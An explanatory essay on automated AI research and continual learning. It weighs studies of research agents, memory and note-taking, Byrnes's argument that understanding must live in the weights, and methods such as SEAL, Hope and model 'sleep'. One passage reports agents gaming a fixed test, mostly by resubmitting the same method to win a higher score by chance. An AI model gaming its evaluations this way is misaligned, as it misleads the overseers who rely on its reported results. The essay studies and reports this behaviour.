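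Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found a better, real-world dataset, but again ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and contributed nothing new. It also spent its whole budget in just over two days. The study covers only two questions, its reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and its core team discloses that some members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents also had far less time than the human authors, who had spent months, but more time might not have helped much because the agents stopped looking for new approaches so early.

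Agents do much better when someone has defined success in advance. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. These included deception, obeying disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy, which here means giving up a correct answer because the user believes something else. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, ran each for about half an hour on one chip, and saw its scores on three to five tests. The researchers kept one more test hidden from the agents. A method failed if it damaged the model's general abilities.

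The agents reduced all ten behaviours, and their best methods also worked on the hidden tests and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The reductions were partial. In two of the runs on sycophancy, for instance, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also paid 28 experienced researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But each researcher had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct comparison. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not improve the agents' performance. This result is more telling, because it suggests that the agents do not need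 people to tell them where to begin on problems of this kind.

The agents' methods were seldom original. On sycophancy, 98% trained a model on its own truthful answers, a variation on a published technique. This again drew out a latent skill, since the model could already give the right answer and had to learn to give it when a user disagreed. Most of the agents' methods for the other behaviours also used the models' own outputs. The study therefore shows that agents can search efficiently among known ways of drawing out good behaviour, which is useful in AI research but perhaps not what a takeoff most depends on.

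### Judging results

In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agents could send drafts to a separate copy of the model for review. Over fifteen rounds, the reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it flagged many of the faults that human experts later found. For example, it flagged that the personas agent had hand-picked the traits it studied. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they never started again. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools.

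So the model could spot serious weaknesses when asked to review, but did not act on them as a researcher. It may therefore already have some of the judgement that research requires. However, the reviewer mixed the fatal objections with many minor ones, and an agent that can't tell which objections are fatal doesn't know when to start again. The rejections also don't prove that the reviewer could recognize quality, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

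Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents were also weak at judgement, even though tests did most of the judging. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score through random variation. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. Such cheating is fairly easy to catch because the tests are fixed. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry more about work that nobody can test directly, where convincing results could contain errors that both people and agents miss.

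Tests in mathematics show how models perform when judging is no longer a problem. FrontierMath Erdős, a test by the research organization Epoch AI, has 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. A model has to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

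Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models solved none. The two solutions cost $218 and $247, but Adamczewski and Bloom estimate an expected cost of about $10,000 per solution when failures are included. Further attempts with Astra, mostly with larger budgets, raised its total to five at a cost of over $220,000. The 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed. Perfect checking ensured that every accepted solution was correct, but Astra still lacked the ideas for most of the problems or could not work them out within those budgets.

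The test may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a proof and fail to translate it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Astra's score of two out of 68 therefore shows what it could do alone on a small fixed budget in September, not the limit of what AI can do in mathematics.

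### Choosing problems

People chose the problems in all three studies. The original authors wrote the questions for Kirgis and colleagues' agents, Chen, Wen and Kirchner picked the ten behaviours and the tests for them, and Bloom selected the conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their test measures how well AI solves problems, not how well it finds them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it.

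Kirgis and colleagues' agents did have to choose smaller problems within the questions they were given. They started with good ones but switched to easier, less interesting ones as their tests failed. This is some evidence that agents are weak at choosing problems, but choosing what a company should work on next is a different task. It depends on what the company can afford, what its competitors have tried and which results would open up further work. A proper test would have to let an agent make that choice and then wait to see whether it turned out well.

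### How much of premise 1 holds

Independent evidence supports premise 1 for engineering, and for much of experiment design when someone supplies a good measure of success. A team that included Anthropic staff reported the agents' success in reducing bad behaviour, but others can check the result because the team published its code and used models that anyone can download.

Other claims depend on what the developers themselves report. In a further experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner let Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early, unreleased version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on a test of good behaviour, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is closer to AI improving its successor than anything the agents did with small models, but outsiders cannot repeat the experiment without access to the unreleased model.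 OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in the 81-page document that OpenAI published about the models. Anthropic uses its own ratings for its index of how much of its research Claude leads. OpenAI still reports that humans often intervene in its longer research tasks.

Nobody has shown that an agent can pursue an open question for days, recognize that its approach has failed and find a better one, or that it can choose which questions are worth pursuing. Kirgis and colleagues tested models that their developers have since surpassed, and newer ones might do better. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had restricted its abilities in AI research. More reasoning at each step improved the papers, which suggests that the models already have some of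 the skill they seem to lack. But when Claude Fable 5 was asked to redesign the agents' software to fix failures from earlier trials, it made sweeping changes based on single examples, and the failures remained. If better prompts and software keep failing to fix these problems, models will have to learn research judgement in training, and premise 1 will depend on whether they can do so from the few slow and ambiguous results that research provides.

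## Memory: notes and long contexts

To learn research judgement on the job, a model has to keep what it learns, and the easiest way to do that is to write it down. Premise 3 looks most secure for memory, since developers already sell assistants that keep notes, but it is less clear that an agent can become a better researcher by reading its own notes.

### What a full window costs

A language model is a stack of layers, often several dozen. To produce a token, it passes the text through the layers once, which researchers call a forward pass. Within a layer, attention lets each token draw on the tokens before it. The layer computes a key for every token, which works like a label, and a value, which holds information. For a later token, the layer computes a query, compares it with all the earlier keys, and takes most from the values whose keys match best. If a user said that the financial year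 starts in April, the model can use that remark when the user later asks about the first quarter.

The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the software stores them in an attention cache instead of computing them again. The cache grows in proportion to the text:

cache size = 2 × layers × numbers per key × bytes per number × tokens.

The factor of 2 is needed because each key comes with a value of the same size. Suppose a model has 60 layers, keys of 1,024 numbers and two bytes per number. Each token then takes up about 246 kilobytes, and a million tokens take up 246 gigabytes, for a single user. The model also has to read through this cache for every token it writes. When it first takes in a long document, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, because each token is compared with all the earlier ones. Some newer designs avoid much of this by using a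 fixed-size summary in most layers, but they lose exact recall.

If an employee's work produces 50,000 tokens of reading, writing and conversation a day, a working year of 250 days produces 12.5 million tokens, the length of about 150 novels. A window of one million tokens would be full after 20 working days. To hold the whole year, the model in the example would need a cache of about three terabytes and would make 156 times as many comparisons as for one million tokens. Larger windows would help, but an agent can read more than 50,000 tokens in a few minutes, so it would still need a way to select what goes back into the window.

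### Choosing what to keep

Retrieval is one way to give a model memory. Software keeps everything outside the model, splits it into passages, and adds the ones that best match the current question to the model's context. This works well when the question resembles the relevant passage. But an agent investigating a crashed training run may miss last month's note about the same fault if the symptoms looked different then.

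Assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT also summarize past conversations and put the summary into the context window at the start of each new one. The model doesn't need a search query to retrieve this information, but it has to ignore whatever is irrelevant. One developer who saved a note about apples found that Claude ignored it when it was irrelevant, while another model, Kimi K2.5, always mentioned it.

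Skill files hold instructions for a kind of task, such as laying out test reports the way a company wants. The agent sees a list of the files and opens one when it seems to apply. A survey, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), describes agents that turn logs of their own work into reusable procedures like these, and teams of agents that share notes on a project.

When an agent fills its context window in the middle of a task, the software replaces the record so far with a summary of a few thousand tokens. This process, called compaction, lets agents work for much longer than their windows would otherwise allow. But the summary can keep a decision and omit the reason for it. Patel found in 2025 that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo an optimization after hard work on it together, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

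Developers have begun to train models to manage their own context. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes context folding, in which an agent opens a separate branch for each subtask and keeps only a short account of the result. This method needs about a tenth as much active context. The essay allows that such methods may be enough for any practical purpose, just as aeroplanes can fly without flapping their wings. The main objection it raises is that in-context learning probably recombines ideas a model already has rather than forming new ones.

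### Training a model to write better notes

A proposal that its author calls "prosaic" continual learning relies most heavily on notes. After doing a task, the model writes short memories that stay permanently in its context window and longer documentation that it can look up. The author thinks this works poorly today mainly because such notes are hard to write. The model has to distinguish what it has just learned from what it had learned before, and predict how a fresh copy of itself will interpret terse notes.

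Reinforcement learning could teach this skill. After a model finished a task and wrote its notes, a fresh copy would get the notes and a new task, usually similar but sometimes unrelated. The training program would reward good results on the new task and subtract a small penalty for the length of the notes. Similar tasks would teach the model what to write down, and unrelated tasks would teach it when to ignore what it reads. The author had not tried this. Like automated adaptation, it should be easiest for tasks whose results are quick to score, and research results seldom are.

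The proposal includes a calculation with invented figures. A model with a window of one million tokens keeps half of it free for the current task. It does ten tasks a day, each of which uses 500,000 tokens and adds 1,000 tokens of permanent memories, so the other half of the window fills up in 50 days. By then, the author expects, the developer will have released a better model that can inherit the memories and shorten them. The author considers 1,000 tokens per task a very high figure, since most memories could simply point to a document. Even at that rate, the model would keep in its window only one token for every 500 it had processed, so the method depends heavily on whether it keeps the right ones.

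In the author's scheme, notes carry information, and greater intelligence comes only with the next model. This may be enough for an office assistant, but premise 4 requires the model itself to get better at things it does badly.

### What notes added in tests

Agents improve when they can look back on earlier work. In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three models sequences of 100 tasks in each of five fields, including law, finance and mathematics. After every task, the agent received feedback and could write or revise skill files. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and field, agents scored higher than when they started each task afresh. The average gain was 16%.

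But the skill files added almost nothing to the average score. With two of the models, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7, Guan and colleagues also tested agents that kept their earlier work and feedback in context but could not write skill files. Across three fields, agents that started fresh averaged 0.469 out of 1, those with only the retained context averaged 0.585, and those that also kept skill files averaged 0.582. Skill files tended to help when an answer had to match exactly and to hurt on open-ended questions, perhaps because they tied the agent to earlier solutions.

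Some of the gain may also have come from learning what the checker would accept. On healthcare questions with one exact answer, GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32% correct to 86%, with or without skill files. It seems unlikely to have learned that much medicine from a few dozen questions. Notes might do better over a year, though, because the raw record would no longer fit in the context window.

A note that helps an agent with one kind of task can hurt its performance on another. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had an agent repair nine kinds of fault in programs. The agent could write itself a note of 360 characters, called a skill, and a program tested each new skill before the agent could keep it. One skill, for errors at the boundaries of a range, raised the agent's score on those errors by 0.40. When the agent used the same skill for everything,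 its score on faults involving missing values fell by 0.46. Its overall score was 0.713 when it used the skill for everything, 0.775 with no new skills, and 0.816 when it used the skill only for boundary errors.

In a longer experiment, the agent built up several skills and scored 0.848, against 0.793 for an agent that never updated its memory. This result depended on labels that identified the kind of fault in each program. Without them, the software had to work out which skill to use, and the score dropped to 0.810. When Cheng and colleagues deliberately supplied the wrong skill in a final test, the agent did worse than if it had learned nothing.

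Two details matter for recursive self-improvement. On 17 occasions, the agent met a kind of fault for which it had already written a skill, but it never produced a better skill that passed the tests, so it did not build on what it had learned. And when Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, memory made no clear difference (0.914 against 0.909), because the model could already do most of the repairs. Notes of this kind help most when a model is weak at a task that recurs in nearly the same form, and research projects seldom involve such close repetition.

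The evidence that notes improve as models do is mixed. Guan and colleagues found that GPT-4o, the weakest model they tested, accumulated many narrow skills and rarely used them, while GPT-5.3-Codex kept a smaller collection and used it more. But in *SkillLearnBench*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of generating skills on 20 realistic tasks and found that stronger models did not reliably write better skills. Every method was better than having no skills, but all struggled with open-ended tasks.

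Checking notes adds further work. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) points out that many systems test new knowledge by rerunning old tasks, which takes a lot of resources and is often impossible once the environment has changed. It proposes using evidence from the agent's ongoing work instead.

### A model that has never seen linear algebra

All these tests used subjects that were covered in the models' training data. In March 2026, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed a thought experiment about what notes and long contexts can do without that help. In it, developers remove linear algebra and everything that depends on it from a model's training data, then put linear algebra textbooks into the trained model's context window. Byrnes asks whether the model could answer hard questions that the books don't answer, and extend the subject.

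Byrnes predicts that it can't. His argument starts from the way concepts in linear algebra build on one another. Linear algebra deals with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and matrices, which are grids of numbers that turn one vector into another. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches or shrinks but keeps on the same line. Understanding that definition requires some idea of what a matrix does to a vector, and later concepts depend on eigenvectors in the same way. For a newcomer, nearly every line of the textbook connects one unfamiliar concept to another.

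A person works up to eigenvectors over weeks, but a model has to make sense of them within a forward pass, which has a fixed number of layers. Information only moves up through the layers, so what layer 7 computes about the 12th word can influence layer 8 at the 72nd word, but not layer 4. If the model builds an understanding of matrices in its middle layers, only the layers above can use it to understand eigenvectors. Suppose a model has 60 layers and needs eight to build each new concept on the last. It can then stack seven concepts in one pass, which is too few for a subject that is ten concepts deep. Familiar subjects don't cause this problem, because the model can start from concepts that training has already stored in its weights.

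Byrnes argues that letting the model take notes as it reads wouldn't solve the problem, because it would read the notes with the same weights that couldn't make sense of the book. A student's notes help her because her brain changed while she wrote them. If she could send them back in time to herself on the first day of the course, they would save her little of the work. He concludes that real understanding has to be in the weights, however long the context window is.

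He also points out that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, that models do worse on unusual private code than on common kinds, and that mathematicians report that models prove theorems but do not come up with useful new concepts. These observations fit his view, but they also fit a milder one, that models do learn new concepts from context, but slowly and badly.

### Imitating a learner

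Byrnes makes a related claim about training. People wrote much of the pretraining text while they were learning, so one might hope that a model picks up how to learn by imitating them.

Byrnes uses the example of a deep Q-network, a program that learns to play Atari games by trial and error and changes its weights as it goes. Suppose a network like a language model is trained to predict a Q-network's moves over a million steps of improvement. Developers then freeze the imitator's weights and let it keep playing. It may match the best play in its training data, but Byrnes predicts that it will not go on improving for another ten million moves, as the Q-network would.

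To do so, the imitator would have to run the Q-network's entire learning procedure inside its own forward passes and keep track of the Q-network's changing weights in its temporary calculations. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could find that procedure by searching through all possible programs, but a real one learns only the closest approximation that fits into a forward pass. Byrnes thinks a language model can similarly imitate someone who has already spent a month on a new branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the learning that person did during the month.

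Several papers claim that networks with fixed weights can learn by trial and error after being trained to imitate programs that learn that way. Byrnes doubts these claims because it is easy to mistake learning a skill from a teacher for learning how to learn. Someone who watches a friend lose to an opponent 20 times, and then beats that opponent on her second try, may simply have learned what works by watching. A better test would end the training data before the teacher reached its best performance and check whether the student overtook it. One reader reported a small success of this sort. A network trained to imitate 50-step runs of a standard procedure for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts kept learning up to step 100. But that procedure needs little more than a running average for each machine, so the result is little evidence about whether a network can imitate a learner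 with millions of weights.

Even if Byrnes is right about imitation, today's models also go through reinforcement learning, which rewards results rather than imitation. His argument about layers is more general, since it would apply to a model however it was trained.

### Can written reasoning replace changed weights?

The main reply is that a model can use many forward passes. Each token it writes is chosen from the output of its top layer and then fed back in at the bottom, so a model with 60 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can perform up to 600,000 steps in sequence. It could work out what a matrix is, write down an explanation, and use that explanation when working on eigenvectors.

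Byrnes answers that the textbook already contains such explanations, and that the model has to interpret any it writes itself from scratch at every token. His critics think the model's own explanations could be much better than the textbook's, because textbooks are written for people. Through reinforcement learning, a model could learn to write explanations that its own lower layers take in quickly, perhaps by analogy with something it knows well. It could also produce several, identify which ones didn't help, and try again.

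Another reply concerns the attention cache. For the token that the model is working on, it makes little difference in principle whether a piece of knowledge comes from the weights or from the cache. This is easiest to see in a simplified form called linear attention. If earlier tokens have keys *k*ᵢ and values *v*ᵢ, and the current token has the query *q*, the layer computes

Σ *v*ᵢ(*k*ᵢ · *q*) = (Σ *v*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ)*q* = *Wq*.

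The matrix *W* acts on the query just as a weight matrix would, and every token the model reads adds to *W*. In this sense, reading changes the network for as long as the text stays in the context window.

However, what a layer stores about a token reflects only the work of the layers beneath it, so the lowest layers store little more than the words themselves. If a model needs 50 layers to reach an insight, only the layers near the top can use it later, unless the model puts it into words. The question is therefore still how much understanding a model can pass to itself in writing. The critic who pressed this point agreed that current models are bad at it. He also thought that reinforcement learning would teach it inefficiently, and that developers might need methods designed specifically for continual learning before they could automate AI research.

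One could also accept much of what Byrnes says but deny that it matters for takeoff. AI research draws on well-developed concepts from statistics, optimization and computer science, which models already have in their weights. Many improvements may need only new combinations of these concepts. When a new concept does appear, developers can include it in the training data of the next model a few months later. Byrnes's standard is far more demanding. He asks what a group of AI systems could achieve if sealed off for the equivalent of a century, during which human geniuses would found whole new sciences. A model could fail that test and still speed up AI research a great deal, though it might run out of ideas sooner than people would.

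The number of layers and the upward flow of information are facts about how these models work. Nobody knows how many layers a new concept takes, so the claim that a subject like linear algebra needs more steps than one pass provides is a conjecture. The claim that written reasoning can't make up the difference is a prediction, as is the critics' belief that training will let it, and nobody has run the linear algebra experiment.

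### The closest experiments

*LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to it. They trained a model with five billion weights on web text filtered down to material suitable for American elementary schools. The model answers sensibly about gravity but describes Schrödinger's cat as a cat with two faces. Li and colleagues then put worked examples of more advanced material in its context window. The examples helped the model use what it already knew but did not give it abilities beyond the elementary curriculum.

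Li and colleagues got much the same result when they changed the weights, so this is weaker support for Byrnes than it first appears. Further training, including reinforcement learning on questions from beyond elementary school, improved the model's advanced mathematics only slightly, and no more than training on elementary questions did. If Byrnes is right, changing the weights should have given a clearer advantage, unless the extra training was too short. The model was also small and was given examples rather than textbooks.

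*Introducing talkie* describes another attempt, with models trained only on text from before 1931. Their developers showed them a few Python functions and asked them to write others, allowing up to 100 tries at each problem. One model wrote a function that decodes a simple cipher. The problem included the encoding function, and the answer differs from it only in having a minus sign instead of a plus. This is remarkable for a model with no knowledge of computers, but extending a subject would require much more. Talkie's window of 2,048 tokens could not hold a chapter of a textbook, let alone several books.

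Other experiments use simpler tasks. In *Nothing from Something* (2026), small models that had learned arithmetic with the digits 1 to 9 could not extend it to zero unaided. Models that had first learned language needed about half as many examples of zero to reach the same accuracy. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) gave language models strings of symbols produced by simple random rules. The models, which are now old, predicted the next symbol less well than programs that merely count which symbols tend to follow which, and reasoning step by step did not close the gap.

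The best evidence on the other side is a network trained specifically to learn from context. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, trained a model with 300 million weights on artificial sequences, each produced by a new set of random rules, so that it could only do well by working out the rules as it read. Its training data contained no real language. With its weights frozen, it then read Wikipedia in six languages. At first it needed eight bits to encode each byte of text, which is no better than random guessing. After a million bytes, roughly the length of two novels, it needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language. It also learned from context to count, carrying digits correctly, and to judge roughly whether a sum was larger than another number.

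So a model with fixed weights can learn something quite new over a long text, at least when its training has rewarded it for doing so. The failures with random strings may be due more to what ordinary training teaches than to a limit on what the network can do. Still, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's model predicts text worse than models trained on real language, and predicting text requires much less than understanding it. Byrnes could fairly say that none of this required a tower of concepts.

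A proper version of Byrnes's test would need two models with linear algebra missing from their training data. One would read the textbooks in its context window, with unlimited room for notes, and the other would train on them. If only the second could then extend linear algebra, Byrnes would be right that the knowledge has to be in the weights. If both failed, as Li and colleagues' results suggest they might, a few textbooks would be too little for a language model to learn from by either method.

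## Online learning: updating the weights from experience

If lasting understanding has to be in the weights, developers could keep training a model after its release. But training on new material damages what the model learned before. According to premise 3, developers can overcome this with methods that are already known or soon will be, and several research groups have published candidate methods.

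### What new training does to old abilities

A toy model with two weights shows the damage. It multiplies one number by weight *w*₁ and another by weight *w*₂, then adds the results. Both weights are 1, and the model has learned that the input (1, 1) should give 2. Now it has to learn that (1, 0) should give 3, but it currently gives 1. Only *w*₁ affects this answer because the second input is 0, so a small training step raises *w*₁ to 1.2. This raises the answer for (1, 0) to 1.2, but it also raises the answer for (1, 1) from 2 to 2.2. When *w*₁ reaches 3, the model gives the right answer for (1, 0), but it gives 4 instead of 2 for (1, 1).

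In general, for a small step of size η,

change in old answer ≈ −η × (error on new example) × (*g*_old · *g*_new).

Here *g*_old and *g*_new list how strongly each weight affects the old and the new answer, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In the toy model, η is 0.1, the error is −2 and the product is 1, which gives the drift of 0.2. If the two answers depended on entirely different weights, the product would be zero and the old answer would not change. In a language model, the same weights affect many answers, so training it on facts about typhoons can make it worse at algebra. Severe loss of this kind is called catastrophic forgetting.

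The toy model can fit both examples, since the weights 3 and −1 give the right answer for each. Training on the new example missed these weights because nothing penalized errors on the old one. If training alternates between the two examples, the weights settle at these values.

The same thing happens in real models. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, trained a Llama model with eight billion weights on 100 facts altered to be false. Afterwards, it correctly answered only 10% of questions about related facts that had not changed. When the training data also included unaltered facts, it correctly answered 52% of these questions and learned the altered facts at least as well as before.

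### Mixing old material with new

It is hard to test whether a model has learned something new, because real news soon enters the training data of newer models and false facts contradict too much of what a model knows. Zheng and colleagues therefore invented events for 2030 to 2035, including a typhoon, the floods it causes in Okinawa and a football World Cup, and checked that they were consistent with one another. Their method, Synapse, has GPT-4.1 write news articles about the events and practice questions, each with a good and a bad answer. A smaller model trains on the articles and then learns to prefer the good answers. Half of the examples in this second stage are general material unrelated to the events, to limit forgetting.

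Zheng and colleagues tested Synapse on three models with four to eight billion weights. After training on 542 facts, the models answered between 65% and 79% of the questions without looking anything up. With the facts in their context windows instead, the same models averaged between 54% and 63%. They got 91% of questions about a single fact right this way, but only 33% of questions about an event's consequences. The models trained with Synapse did far better on consequences but often got exact figures wrong, such as the typhoon's wind speed. Giving them ten retrieved facts as well removed this weakness, so notes may remain useful even to a model that can update its weights.

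The results on consequences seem to support Byrnes, who argues that real understanding has to be in the weights, but some of the advantage of Synapse's models is a greater readiness to answer. The models that relied on context declined to answer 44% of these questions, while Synapse had trained its models not to decline when they had the information and had given them practice questions of the same kind.

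Training on the events alone damaged other abilities. The Llama model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 44.5% to 40.4%, and its score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, fell from 22.8% to 14.0%. With general material mixed in, Llama scored 43.8% and 24.8%. Another model, Olmo, recovered only part of its loss on MMLU-Pro. The largest losses were in mathematics and computer science, which an automated AI researcher would need most, and in chemistry. All three subjects hardly came up in the news articles.

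So mixing in old material is a workable defence for a developer who has suitable material and can afford to train on it again. However, Synapse taught the models all the facts at once, so the experiment doesn't show what would remain after a hundred separate updates. It also used more than 50 practice examples per fact, written by a much stronger model, and the best model in the world would have no stronger model to write them.

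### A model that writes its own exercises

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had a model write its own training material. In their method, SEAL, the model reads a short passage and writes several lists of statements that follow from it. For each list, a training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the statements, then tests the copy on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. The program then trains the original model to write more lists like the one that helped most, so the model learns to write more useful training material.

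Before this training, a Qwen model with seven billion weights answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage itself hardly helped (33.5%), but training on statements the model wrote itself raised the score to 39.7%. After SEAL trained the model to write better statements, the score rose to 47.0%, slightly higher than with statements written by GPT-4.1 (46.3%). When the model had to learn 200 passages together, SEAL still did best at 43.8%, but its lead over statements the model wrote without SEAL's training (41.0%) fell from about seven points to about three.

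In a second experiment, a model with one billion weights chose how to train itself on visual puzzles from a list of data transformations and training settings. Its choices led to a correct solution 72.5% of the time, against 20% before it had learned to choose. But the test had only eight puzzles, selected because a model of this size could solve them with the right training, and a training method designed by people solved all eight.

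SEAL is close to automated adaptation, but people still arrange much of the training. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a model's plan for changing itself could in principle be any program, including one that gathers data or rewrites the software around the model. SEAL lets the model choose only training data and settings. Each passage also comes with questions and correct answers, so the model never has to work out how to check what it has learned.

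Testing each lesson is also slow, taking 30 to 45 seconds, because the program has to fine-tune and evaluate a whole model. Two rounds with 50 passages and five lists per passage require 500 trials, which take about four to six hours if run one after another. That is practical for short passages, but not for research decisions that take months to judge.

SEAL also forgets. When Zweiger and colleagues updated the model after each passage in a stream, its scores on earlier passages gradually declined. They had not tried to prevent this, and the model did not collapse completely, so the result is a baseline for later methods to improve on.

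### Storing new knowledge in separate weights

Another defence is to keep the old weights fixed and store new knowledge in additional ones. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the model and trains a small set of new weights, called an adapter. Doc-to-LoRA, a method from February 2026, turns a document into an adapter. Transformer compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for small changes but could never turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Adapters can also change the model's old answers, because they alter the output of the layers they are attached to. SEAL trained with adapters, and the model still gradually forgot what it had learned earlier. The main advantage of adapters is that a developer can remove one and get the original model back.

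Titans, a network design published by Google researchers at the end of 2024, includes a small memory network that keeps training while the model is in use. The rest of the model stays frozen. The memory network learns to produce the right value for each key, much as attention looks up earlier tokens. When its prediction for new text is badly wrong, it takes a small training step to store the text, while older memories slowly decay. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, this memory has a fixed size, unlike an attention cache. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights. After fine-tuning for the task, Titans answered more than 90% of questions that required combining facts scattered through a million tokens.

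Hope, a later design from the same group, has a chain of memory blocks that update at different rates. One block might update every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000. The fast blocks pick up new details, while the slow ones retain information for longer. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) presents the approach behind Hope as a way to reduce or even completely avoid catastrophic forgetting.

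The most interesting test used two languages new to the model, Manchu and Kalamang. Google's researchers took a Llama model with eight billion weights, replaced part of each layer with Hope's memory blocks, and gave it material on one language and then the other. An ordinary model that relied on its context window translated much worse when it had to handle both languages. The version with three levels of memory did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately.

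This is progress against forgetting, but it covers only two languages. Bing Liu, a specialist in continual learning whom Transformer interviewed, thinks such models are "probably just" forgetting a little less. He objects that people still have to feed them neatly packaged data. A true continual learner, he says, would gather its own data and work out what problem it was trying to solve. When an investor asked Ali Behrouz, the Hope paper's lead author, whether the approach might be enough, he said it might, "but I doubt that".

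### Sleep

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) adds a phase in which the model receives no new information. When a fast memory block is due for an update that would overwrite some of what it holds, the software first computes the update without applying it. It then activates a small set of unused weights in the next, slower block and trains only these until the model with the update behaves like the model without it. Then it applies the update. The slower block now holds what the fast one lost, and its older weights have not changed.

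The second part of the phase, called dreaming, builds on SEAL. The model generates practice material about what it has recently learned, with randomly chosen parts of the network switched on to mix in unrelated knowledge. The software selects the most promising pieces, trains copies of the model on them, and rewards the model for the pieces that help.

On SEAL's test, the full method scored 48.9% for a single passage and 46.2% for 200, while SEAL scored 46.7% and 43.2%. Without dreaming, the method scored 35.7% and 36.2%. So most of the ability to learn facts came from self-written practice, as in SEAL, and moving memories between blocks added a few points. In mathematics, a Qwen model with eight billion weights improved from 73.8% to 79.2% on one year's problems from an American competition, but only from 68.1% to 69.0% on the next year's.

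Each sleep also uses up some spare weights. The fast blocks get theirs back once a slower block has taken over their contents, but the slowest block has no slower block to pass its contents to. A model that learned for years would presumably need either a great many spare weights or some way to decide what to discard.

Google publicized the method in a blog post on 27 October 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, the post describes a fixed design that learns under rules set by people, though many people took it to mean that a model was now making itself smarter. The post gives no figure for the computation a sleep requires and no plan to use the method in a product, and nobody outside the team had repeated the results. The new facts came from documents rather than conversations with users.

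None of these experiments updated a model with more than eight billion weights, while Transformer cites an estimate of about a trillion for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Transformer also reports some evidence that larger language models forget more. The experiments mostly tested models on facts, languages, puzzles and school mathematics, where the researchers already had the answers. For premise 3, they make it plausible that developers can write facts into weights with a tolerable loss of old abilities. They offer much less support for the idea that a model could use months of its own work to improve its research judgement.

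### The cost of changing weights

Even a method that worked at full size would be expensive to offer to everyone. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Companies therefore serve users in batches, and the chip reads each weight once for the whole batch. A model with eight billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The chip can read those 16 gigabytes once to produce a token for each of 100 users, but it would have to read 1,600 gigabytes if each user had a separately trained copy. Adapters would reduce the problem, because 100 adapters with 40 million weights each would add only eight gigabytes to the shared model.

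Titans would need a separate memory network for each user. Hope would be much harder to serve, because it can change almost all of its weights in every session. Both must also do some training while they answer. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* therefore predicts that online learning will appear first where many people can share the same updated weights, such as in a firm that pays for a model trained on its own code, documents and messages. A firm that pays a senior engineer more than $200,000 a year might find this worthwhile.

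An AI company automating its own research would be in the same position as such a firm. Thousands of copies could use the same weights during the day, and the company could combine their experience into one update at night. Serving costs are therefore a serious obstacle to giving every consumer a personal model, but a much smaller one to a takeoff. Frequent updates would still be impractical if each one cost as much as a full training run, and Google has not published the figures needed to rule this out.

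If a model's weights keep changing after release, the safety tests that the company ran beforehand also become less reliable, as Choi warned. The abstract of a keynote talk, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, points out that many alignment methods assume a single static model.

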